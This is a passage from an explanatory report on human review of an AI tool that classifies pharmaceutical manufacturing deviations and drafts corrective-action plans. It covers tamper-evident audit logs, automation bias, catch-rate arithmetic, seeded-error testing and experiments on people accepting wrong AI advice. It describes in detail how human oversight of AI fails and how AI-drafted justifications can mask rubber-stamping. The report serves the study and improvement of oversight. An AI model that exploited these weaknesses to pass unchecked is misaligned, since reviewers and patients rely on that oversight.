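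The plant can catch this only if it keeps a copy of the original fingerprint, 04, where the forger cannot reach it. It could store the copy in the signed deviation record or send it daily to a separate system. The copy would also reveal that someone had deleted the last entry, which the log alone would not show because the remaining two entries would still form a valid chain.

In the toy version, many words share the same total. Real systems use cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it infeasible to find other data with the same fingerprint. Neither Part 11 nor the GMP texts require a hash chain. The draft of Annex 11 mentions checksums for verifying data moved to an archive, and suggests printing a hash code on the signature page when someone signs an electronic record on paper. Locked audit trails and restricted administrator rights may be enough for many plants,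 but a hash chain lets outsiders check the log themselves.

A chain does not show that an entry was accurate when it was recorded. If the software recorded "displayed" when the page had failed to load, the chain would preserve that error.

### What the log shows about the reviewer

With a reliable log, the company can show that its system sent "low" to the reviewer's screen at 10:05, that someone using the reviewer's account chose "high" at 10:14, and that the same account signed a minute later. The login controls and signature rules connect the account to a person, but neither they nor the log can show that the reviewer thought about the leaflets.

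*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a related criticism of ordinary AI logs: they describe the system through inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The paper argues that system-level logs are insufficient for complying with Article 12 in high-risk workflows, and proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and AI. This argument has some basis in Article 12, which requires logging events that help the deployer monitor the system's operation. But the article does not specify a record of how a person exercised oversight, and even a very detailed trace records actions, so a reader still has to infer whether the person was paying attention.

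Logged time on screen can be strong evidence that a reviewer did not read a file. A CAPA file of 1,000 words takes about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the reviewer signs 20 seconds after opening it, they almost certainly did not read it in that session. They may have read a printed copy or discussed it in a meeting that morning, but the company has good reason to ask.

Long review times are much weaker evidence than short ones. Between 10:05 and 10:15, a reviewer could have checked the batch record carefully, made a phone call or had a coffee. Once reviewers know that managers count the minutes, they can also leave the file open while they do something else. A plant might use very short times to select cases for a second look, but it should not treat every review above a minimum time as a proper one.

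The content of the reviewer's reason is usually better evidence. "Agree with AI" could apply to any deviation. "Two other batches ran on line 4 that night, and both have the same leaflet feeder" contains facts that weren't in the suggestion, so somebody must have looked elsewhere. A record that the reviewer opened the batch file at 10:08 would support that conclusion. The reason loses most of its value as evidence if the tool can also draft it.

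These entries matter only if somebody reads them. Under the draft of Annex 11, people who were not directly involved in the work should review audit trails, focus on the greater risks and verify the reasons for changes, normally before the batch goes on sale. For AI suggestions, these people could look for identical reasons across many cases and for reviewers who kept requesting new suggestions until they got a convenient one. The draft already lists repetition of activities among the things an audit trail review should detect.

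### Whether to keep rejected suggestions

Companies have legitimate reasons to want to delete suggestions that reviewers reject. Investigators have never had to keep every idea they considered and dropped. A wrong "low" in the file could confuse a later reader, or a claimant's lawyer could present a rejected draft as the company's own finding. Reviewers may also hesitate to disagree with the tool if they expect each disagreement to stay on their record for years. Most rejected text is useless once the case is closed.

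The reasons for keeping rejected suggestions are stronger than the reasons for deleting them. If the company deletes them, the log contains only suggestions that reviewers accepted, and nobody can measure how often the tool is wrong or whether people correct it. The company also loses its best evidence that its reviewers make their own decisions. Rejected suggestions differ from a colleague's passing thoughts because the tool produces them systematically and may repeat the same error at every site.

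In the most important case, the reverse of the leaflet example, the tool proposes "high", the reviewer chooses "low", and a patient later takes the wrong dose. An inspector would want to see this suggestion more than any other, and the company would have the most reason to lose it. If a rule allowed companies to delete rejected suggestions, this one would disappear in the ordinary course of business, without anyone falsifying a record.

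A plant can meet most of the objections by keeping rejected suggestions in the log, outside the signed deviation file, with a clear status such as "rejected by reviewer, not a company finding". It should keep everything shown on screen, including repeated attempts. There is less reason to store text for years if the model generated it but nobody saw it. For a CAPA draft, it is normally enough to keep the version first displayed and the version signed, without recording every keystroke in between.

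### Limits from data protection and employment law

The log contains personal data about the reviewer, and the incident report may name the operator who found the leaflets. Under the GDPR, a company may process such data only for specified purposes, must collect only what it needs for those purposes and must keep it no longer than necessary. The company must also tell reviewers what it records about them and why.

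A plant can still keep the signed decision until 2032 under these limits, because the GDPR allows processing that a legal obligation requires and exempts it from the right to erasure. The obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a European plant that also sells in the United States cannot rely on Part 11 alone to justify keeping the record.

Keeping time-on-screen data for five years is much harder to justify, because the data contains little information about the batch and a good deal about the reviewer. A plant that uses it to pick cases for a second check could delete it after, say, three months and keep only the result of that check. Recording mouse movements or filming the reviewer's face would be even harder to justify, because it is more intrusive and still cannot establish what the reviewer was thinking.

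National employment law can add a step. In Germany, the works council has a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A log with names and times can do that, even if the employer only wants to monitor the tool. The plant should agree with the council on who can see individual results, for what purposes and for how long.

Data protection can conflict with the hash chain as well. If an entry contains the operator's name and the company later has to erase that name, the fingerprints no longer match. The company can avoid this by keeping names and free text in a separate store and putting only a reference number and a fingerprint of the text in the chain. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain, but the fingerprint may still be personal data as long as anyone can connect it to the operator.

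## Models of how the errors of tool and reviewer combine

Before a plant adopts the deviation tool, it needs to know whether reviewers will miss fewer serious deviations with it than without it. That depends mainly on the catch rate. Two psychological models explain why the catch rate may be lower than a manager would expect, and simple arithmetic shows how high it has to be for the tool to reduce misses.

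### Limited attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, and of automation bias. Researchers had usually treated the two problems separately. The paper explains both by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling well.

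The habit of accepting suggestions unchecked can reinforce itself. When a reviewer accepts a suggested "low" classification without opening the batch record and nothing bad happens, opening the record seems less worthwhile next time. An obvious failure makes reviewers more careful for a while, but a wrongly classified deviation may not be discovered for months.

Reviewers who open the batch record may still miss the tool's error, because people can look at contradictory information without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

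The computer simulation in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. A plant could similarly have reviewers classify some deviations without an AI suggestion.

### The reviewer's threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence. *Beyond detection rate* sets out a version in which the evidence in each case is a point on a single scale, and a person answers "yes" if it lies above a threshold. Here, the reviewer decides whether a deviation is high-risk. A miss is a high-risk deviation whose evidence falls below the reviewer's threshold, and a false alarm is a lesser deviation whose evidence falls above it.

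Reviewers can therefore do badly because they cannot tell serious deviations from minor ones (low sensitivity) or because they require too much evidence before choosing "high" (a strict threshold). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same distinction to people who look for errors in AI output. Advice can move the threshold without changing sensitivity. For example, a reviewer who sees that the AI suggested "low" may want stronger evidence before choosing "high".

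It is reasonable for a reviewer to move somewhat toward the tool's rating. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deviations are high-risk, so the odds that any one of them is high-risk are 1 to 9. The tool correctly rates 90 of the 100 as high and never overrates a lesser deviation. Of the 910 it does not rate as high, 10 are high-risk, so the odds for these are 1 to 90. For one of these 910, a reviewer who knows the figures needs evidence ten times as strong to become as suspicious as they would be without the tool's rating. But missing a high-risk deviation usually does much more harm than an unnecessary inquiry, so the reviewer should choose "high" well before being certain.

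Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, used a simulated quality-control task to measure how an aid's advice shifts people's threshold for rejecting a product. Eighty students judged from the length of bars on a screen whether to pass or reject each product, first alone and then with an aid that was right 90% or 70% of the time. When the aid displayed "Pass", the threshold for rejection rose by 1.2 standard deviations (the statistical unit of spread) among students who had the better aid and feedback after each decision, and by 0.2 among those who had the worse aid and no feedback.

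If a reviewer misses 5% of high-risk deviations when working alone, a shift of 0.2 would raise the miss rate to about 7%, a shift of 1.2 to about 33%, and a shift of about 1.6 to 50%. These estimates hold if the distributions are bell-shaped, sensitivity is unchanged, and the tool's errors are no harder to spot than other high-risk cases.

Overall accuracy can hide a change in how much evidence reviewers require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Those who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to answer "yes" than those without AI, although neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed. This is another reason for a plant to track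 its results on high-risk deviations separately.

The two models make different predictions:

| Condition | Attention | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy workload | Other tasks compete for attention, so the reviewer checks less | No direct prediction, though less time to gather evidence would lower sensitivity |
| More reliable tool | Checking seems less worthwhile | "Low" is stronger evidence, so the threshold for "high" rises |
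| Rare errors | Few failures draw attention back | The reviewer expects few serious cases and needs more evidence to recognise one |

Both models predict that people will miss more errors when errors are rare, and experiments on visual search support this. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of cases contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in the threshold. The tool's errors would also occur in about 1% of cases, at 10 among the 910 deviations it does not rate as high. Reading a deviation report is slower than searching an image, so the percentages for missed targets may not carry over.

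### The break-even catch rate

Of the 100 high-risk deviations, the tool under-classifies 10, while a reviewer working alone would miss 5. If *c* is the catch rate, the tool and reviewer together miss 10(1 − *c*). This is less than 5 only if *c* is greater than 0.5.

If the reviewer catches 80% of the tool's 10 errors, the pair misses 2 high-risk deviations, 3 fewer than the reviewer alone. If the reviewer catches 30%, the pair misses 7. The plant could then truthfully report that human review removes 30% of the tool's errors, even though it would have missed only 5 deviations without the tool.

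The break-even catch rate depends on how often the tool under-classifies. If it under-classified 20 of the 100, the catch rate would have to exceed 0.75 for the pair to miss fewer than the reviewer alone. If it under-classified only 4, the pair would miss fewer at any catch rate.

This calculation ignores false alarms. A reviewer who changed every class to "high" would have a perfect catch rate but create 900 unnecessary full inquiries. It also assumes the reviewer accepts all 90 correct "high" suggestions. At a catch rate of 0.8, wrongly lowering 3 of them would cancel the tool's advantage. People made this kind of mistake in the face-matching study *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, where those with an automated aid were on average less accurate than the aid alone because they failed to correct some of its errors or overturned some of its correct decisions.

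Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula that includes both kinds of mistake. Let *h* be the reviewer's accuracy alone and *t* the tool's. Let *w* be the share of wrong advice that the reviewer follows despite having been right, and *r* the share of right advice that the reviewer adopts after having been wrong. If the errors are independent and nobody changes an answer that the tool agrees with, the accuracy of the pair is:

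*ht* + *h*(1 − *t*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*tr*

Across ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, *w* was about 0.20 and *r* about 0.34. With these values, the 100 high-risk deviations divide as follows:

| Reviewer's own judgement | Tool | Deviations | Missed by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.5 | 3.0 |
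| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 100 | 5.4 |

The catch rate here is 0.76, well above break-even. The simpler calculation gives 2.4 misses, but the tool and reviewer together miss 5.4, slightly more than the reviewer alone, because the reviewer rejects most of the correct advice that would have helped. A plant therefore has to measure how often reviewers lower a correct "high" as well as how often they catch a wrong "low".

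### When both make the same mistakes

If the reviewer's errors were independent of the tool's and the suggestion had no influence, the reviewer would miss 5% of the tool's 10 errors, or 0.5 deviations on average, for a catch rate of 0.95. People who assume that a second check can only help expect this result.

Assuming that the tool and reviewer err independently is too optimistic if some deviations are hard for everyone. Suppose 10 of the 100 high-risk deviations have vague reports, and the tool misses 6 of these and the reviewer 4. Among the other 90, the tool misses 4 and the reviewer 1, so the totals are still 10 and 5. Even if the errors are independent within each group, they both miss about 2.4 deviations on average, nearly five times the 0.5 expected if errors were independent across all 100. The share of the tool's misses that the reviewer catches falls from 0.95 to 0.76.

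*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1980s experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently developed versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Berger and colleagues found signs of correlated errors in people too. When an AI was wrong and a first person had disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer chose against that answer in only 47% of cases.

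Shared difficulty cannot explain every low catch rate. In the running example, a reviewer who judged each case as before would catch at least 5 of the tool's 10 errors, because that reviewer misses only 5 high-risk deviations in total. If the measured catch rate is clearly below 0.5, introducing the tool has probably changed how the reviewer works, for instance through automation bias or a heavier workload.

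*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that whether a particular person is independent of a particular machine should be measured, and that how a company organises the review can easily destroy this independence. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record the clinician's unaided judgement, run the model on the same case and count how often both are wrong. A plant could do this with closed deviations, but it would need a great many of them because shared errors are rare. In an invented example with error rates of 9.5% and 7.5%, even a pair with independent errors would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

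Using a second AI model as the checker may not help much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

### Fewer errors to practise on

A reviewer who checks forty deviations a week would encounter about 20 of the tool's under-classifications a year. If a new version made a tenth as many, the reviewer would encounter about two a year. Both psychological models predict that the reviewer would catch a smaller share of them.

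An improvement in the tool can therefore make the combined result worse. Suppose a new version under-classifies 4 high-risk deviations instead of 10, but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The tool and reviewer together then miss 2.8 deviations instead of 2. That is still fewer than the 5 the reviewer would miss alone, so the plant has no reason to abandon the tool, but it should not assume that a model upgrade leaves the reviewer's performance unchanged.

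Seeded errors might give reviewers some of the practice they lack, but the evidence from visual search is not encouraging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Measuring the catch rate is a stronger reason to use seeded errors.

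### How many seeded errors to use

A plant would have to re-examine about 2,900 deviations to find 29 natural under-classifications at the tool's error rate, but it can place 29 seeded errors in the queue much sooner.

If the reviewer catches all 29 seeded errors, the plant can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. At a true miss rate of 10%, the chance of catching all 29 would be 0.9^29, or about 0.047, and at a higher miss rate it would be lower. With 28 seeded errors the chance would be 0.052, just above the 0.05 that 95% confidence allows.

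| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if the reviewer catches all of them |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 50% | 5 |
| Miss rate below 20% | 14 |
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 |

Catching five out of five seeded errors would be enough to show that the reviewer's catch rate is above the break-even point of 0.5. To support a miss rate below 10%, the plant needs 29 seeded errors if the reviewer catches them all, or 46 if the reviewer misses one.

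The test is hard to pass, since a reviewer whose true miss rate is 5% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. One miss therefore does not prove poor work. A plant could pool the results of several reviewers, but it would then learn only their average and could overlook a reviewer who misses half.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to miss each seeded error and that one result does not affect the next. Both can fail. A reviewer who spots one planted case may read the next twenty more carefully, and colleagues may warn each other. The seeded errors must also resemble the tool's real ones. Catching 29 leaflets for the wrong strength is weak evidence that the reviewer would notice a CAPA draft that leaves out two affected batches.

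### Faults that appear only in aggregate

A "low" risk rating that looks plausible in a single case can still be part of a suspicious run. Suppose 10% of deviations should be high-risk, and one site has had none in its last 60. The expected number is 6, and the probability of getting none by chance is 0.9^60, or about 0.002. After only 10 deviations, that probability would have been about 0.35, too high to cause alarm. To notice such a run, somebody has to look at the site's results together, as happened in the periodic review in Bhandari's case.

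This calculation also assumes that deviations are independent, meaning that one being high-risk doesn't change the probability that the next is. Deviations often come in clusters, though. Three reports caused by a single faulty feeder are closer to one event than to three. If the 60 reports came from 20 separate events, and all reports from the same event had the same class, the probability of no high-risk ones would be 0.9^20, or about 0.12.

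The calculation also assumes that 10% of that site's deviations are truly high-risk. If only 3% are, the probability of a run of 60 without one is about 0.16, not 0.002. The result is therefore a good reason to have an expert reclassify a sample of the site's files, which can settle whether the tool or the 10% was wrong.

### The value the models cannot supply

The catch rates of 0.8 and 0.3 were assumptions. The psychological models predict whether the catch rate will rise or fall if the workload grows or the tool improves, but not its starting value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Most measured catch rates come from tasks other than deviation review, so a plant that wants to know its own reviewers' catch rate, *c*, has to measure it on the errors its own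 tool makes.

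## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people accept it. People given wrong advice still reached the right answer in from a fifth to more than nine-tenths of cases, depending on the task, the error and the person. None of these experiments tested people who review deviations or other GMP records, but a plant's staff can learn from them which kinds of error people tend to miss.

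### From a flight simulator to mammograms

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated flight using instruments that were always right. Students who also had an automated aid, which was usually right, did worse than those who had only the instruments. The students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong instructions even when the instruments contradicted them.

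The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

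A BI-RADS category is a judgement on an ordered scale, like a risk class of low, medium or high, so the result is worrying for a plant that relies on reviewers to correct such classes. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the accuracy gained from correct advice with the accuracy lost to wrong advice, so it does not show how much harm the wrong advice did on its own.

A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, also measured accuracy without advice. Clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from either a standard model or a systematically biased one. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI, according to the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3.

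### Doctors and language models with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested written advice, which is more like the CAPA draft. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors received the model's original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

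Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the six recommendations in the altered set were still sound. If these helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the other three cases, where it would average about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

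Every doctor in this trial had access to advice, so it can't show whether the flawed set was worse than no advice. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, allows a rough comparison. Its 58 doctors scored 71.4% with a language model's unaltered output and 42.6% with conventional resources only. The doctors with the flawed set scored 73.3% a few months later. The two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, but it is quite possible that a tool with errors in half its recommendations still raised doctors' average scores. A plant could likewise see better average results from a tool that speeds up routine deviations but misleads reviewers on the serious ones.

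### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a tool's own mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used real mistakes. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then could change each answer after seeing one from CORA, an assistant that uses a language model and cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

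The published counts also make it possible to separate the decisions by whether CORA was right:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing it | Doctors right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

CORA tended to fail on questions that the doctors also found hard. They got only 52% of those questions right on their own, and seeing CORA's wrong answers reduced this to 34%, which is the catch rate. In 17 decisions, a doctor gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from CORA, and in 15 of these the doctor had judged that a cited source supported CORA's answer. A manager who saw only the overall accuracy would think the review was working well.

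These doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. A reviewer who sees the suggestion "low" immediately on opening a deviation has no earlier answer of their own to defend.

The tool made far fewer errors in a trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where it was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Pathologists' accuracy fell in 32 readings after they saw the model's prediction, and 12 of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This kind of harm was possible only in the 120 readings where the model was wrong, so it occurred in 10% of the readings where it could have.

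### Inspecting circuit boards and checking documents

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to factory quality control. At a Siemens plant, 48 workers had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI system gave each board a quality score. Workers who saw only the score overruled 86.4% of the AI's wrong predictions. Those who also saw a heatmap of suspected defects overruled 96.9%.

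This is much better than the dermatologists did, but the AI's accuracy figures imply that the result is based on only about five errors in 200 images. Each worker could also compare the board with a picture of a faultless one, while someone reviewing a deviation has no such reference.

Workers who saw only the score also overruled some of the AI's correct warnings. As a result, they found 82.0% of the defective boards, while the AI alone flagged 92.9%.

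The same paper reports an experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw only a score overruled 57.7% of the AI's wrong predictions. They found 90.4% of the images with lesions, while the AI alone found 71.4%. But their accuracy figures imply that they also reported a lesion in about 32% of the images without one, compared with 7% for the AI.

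The best evidence on document checking comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. They had written the suggestions themselves, basing the errors on ones that language models had made. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong.

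| Error in the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure for the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke a definition in the instructions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen, so participants did not have to remember them, but they did have to understand how a definition applied to the table. On this evidence, a reviewer would be much more likely to notice a wrong batch number in a CAPA draft than a "low" that contradicts the plant's definition. Beck and colleagues did not test omissions, such as a draft that leaves out two affected batches. Omissions could be even harder to notice, because there is no wrong figure on the screen to check.

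A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Nor did it matter whether the first three suggestions, which the researchers did not count, were all correct or all wrong. Participants who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer wrong ones. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, which is another reason not to judge a review by how long it takes.

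According to Gies College of Business (2026), two experiments examined how willing auditors were to rely on AI-based information, not whether they caught errors in it. The researchers write for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that experienced auditors who lacked the digital skills now expected of them reacted defensively to such advice. That would make them more likely to reject good suggestions. None of the studies covers pharmacovigilance, the assessment of reported side effects.

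### Better than the better of the two

A reviewer using an AI tool can do better than the reviewer alone but worse than the tool alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In the paper, "synergy" means that the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. For example, say a reviewer alone would miss 5 of 100 high-risk deviations and the tool alone would miss 3. If they miss 4 together, the tool has helped the reviewer, but there is no synergy because the tool alone would miss fewer.

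People with AI did better than people alone, with an average Hedges' *g* of 0.64. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If scores are bell-shaped, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did slightly worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone, with an average *g* of −0.23.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one study illustrate this. People classified bird images correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task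 are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, showed a loss (*g* = −0.27). Creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, showed a gain (*g* = 0.19). The 34 results for creation tasks were too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from how the work is divided. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then picks one, which helps only if the person can tell which is right. In creation tasks, the person can supply the knowledge and let the AI do the routine writing.

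Choosing a risk class is a decision task. Writing a CAPA plan is a creation task, but approving one that the tool has written is closer to a decision. The gain for creation tasks is therefore a reason to let investigators write with AI, but it is weak evidence about whether a reviewer will find the errors in a finished draft.

When a person must make the decision, a plant cannot use the tool alone, so the first question is whether the tool improves its reviewers' decisions. In these experiments, it did on average. Comparing reviewers' results with the tool's own is still useful because it shows how many correct suggestions reviewers fail to use. Radiologists in a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions too little weight, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), and their average performance did not improve.

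The pattern has held for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers for *AutoAnalysis*, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Both figures also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so neither measures how often reviewers catch wrong advice.

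Trials with doctors fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who used AI for a first or second opinion did better than those with conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* reports that they had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

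In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 analysis is too pessimistic because its participants had little chance to learn. In a typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. Their results were somewhat better on average (*g* = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), though the uncertainty is large. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the better results.

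The objection is reasonable, but it does not help most quality departments. A reviewer who approves "low" may never learn that the class should have been "high". Unless the plant gives reviewers feedback, for instance on how they did on seeded errors, they are in much the same position as the participants who received none.

### Expertise, training and warnings

Expertise partly protects reviewers from wrong advice. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of those images. Junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and people defer more when an output is hard to check. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes clinicians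 as more resilient than laypeople, but reports that they also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view.

Experts may also notice one kind of error and miss another. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which education experts revised deliberately wrong marks for students' work. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the mark was too harsh, the error remaining after revision was 22% larger if the experts believed an AI system had given the mark than if they believed a person had. When the mark was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference. A plant should therefore test its reviewers on both classes that are too low and classes that are too high.

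There is no good evidence here on whether AI training protects people from wrong advice. All participants in both Pakistan trials received AI training, so neither trial could compare them with untrained doctors. In the 2025 trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent a large loss in performance when the advice was wrong, so a plant that relies on a shorter course should not assume it has dealt with automation bias.

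The evidence on general warnings has the same gap. Senoner and colleagues told all their radiologists that the AI could make mistakes. Those who saw only the AI's score still accepted 42% of its wrong predictions, but they might have accepted more without the warning. More specific cues look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which a rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy, together with a note on the model's general accuracy, raised the doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

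Beck and colleagues found that participants with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers measured attitudes but did not change them, so the study does not show that a plant could make its reviewers more accurate by telling them to distrust the tool.

### How a quality department differs

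The advice was wrong in 30% of the mammograms counted in the results, half of the altered cases in Pakistan and 57% of the emissions tables counted in the results. The deviation tool in the running example makes errors far less often, so these experiments may overstate how often reviewers would catch the errors of such a tool.

Other differences could make the experiments underestimate how often reviewers catch wrong advice. A volunteer with six written cases can't phone the packing hall, open the batch record or return to the file later. The volunteer also doesn't sign a record that an inspector may read years later. Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability for the outcome, tiredness and workload among the factors that researchers think influence automation bias. Having to sign gives a reviewer a reason to check carefully, but the reviewer may also have many other files to check and a manager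 who wants the batch released that day.

Nobody knows how these differences balance out, or how attention and skill change after the single session that most experiments last.

### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green concludes from research of this kind that people are largely unable to provide the oversight that governments often require as a condition of letting officials use an algorithm. He argues that policies requiring this oversight therefore create a false sense of security. In his view, they also legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any objection to the algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

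Green was writing about governments, but the argument also applies to factories. A vendor that knows its classifier is weak on packing deviations could tell a plant not to worry because a qualified reviewer checks every classification. If the plant buys the tool and a reviewer approves a wrong "low", investigators might conclude that the reviewer should have been more careful. Under draft Annex 22, the plant could even test the model less because a person makes the decision, though it would then have to monitor that person's performance.

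The dermatologists in the CORA study could judge to some extent when to rely on AI. They switched to CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, but in only 35% of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence allows when it says that experiments by Green and Chen "proved" that people cannot judge when to rely on AI.

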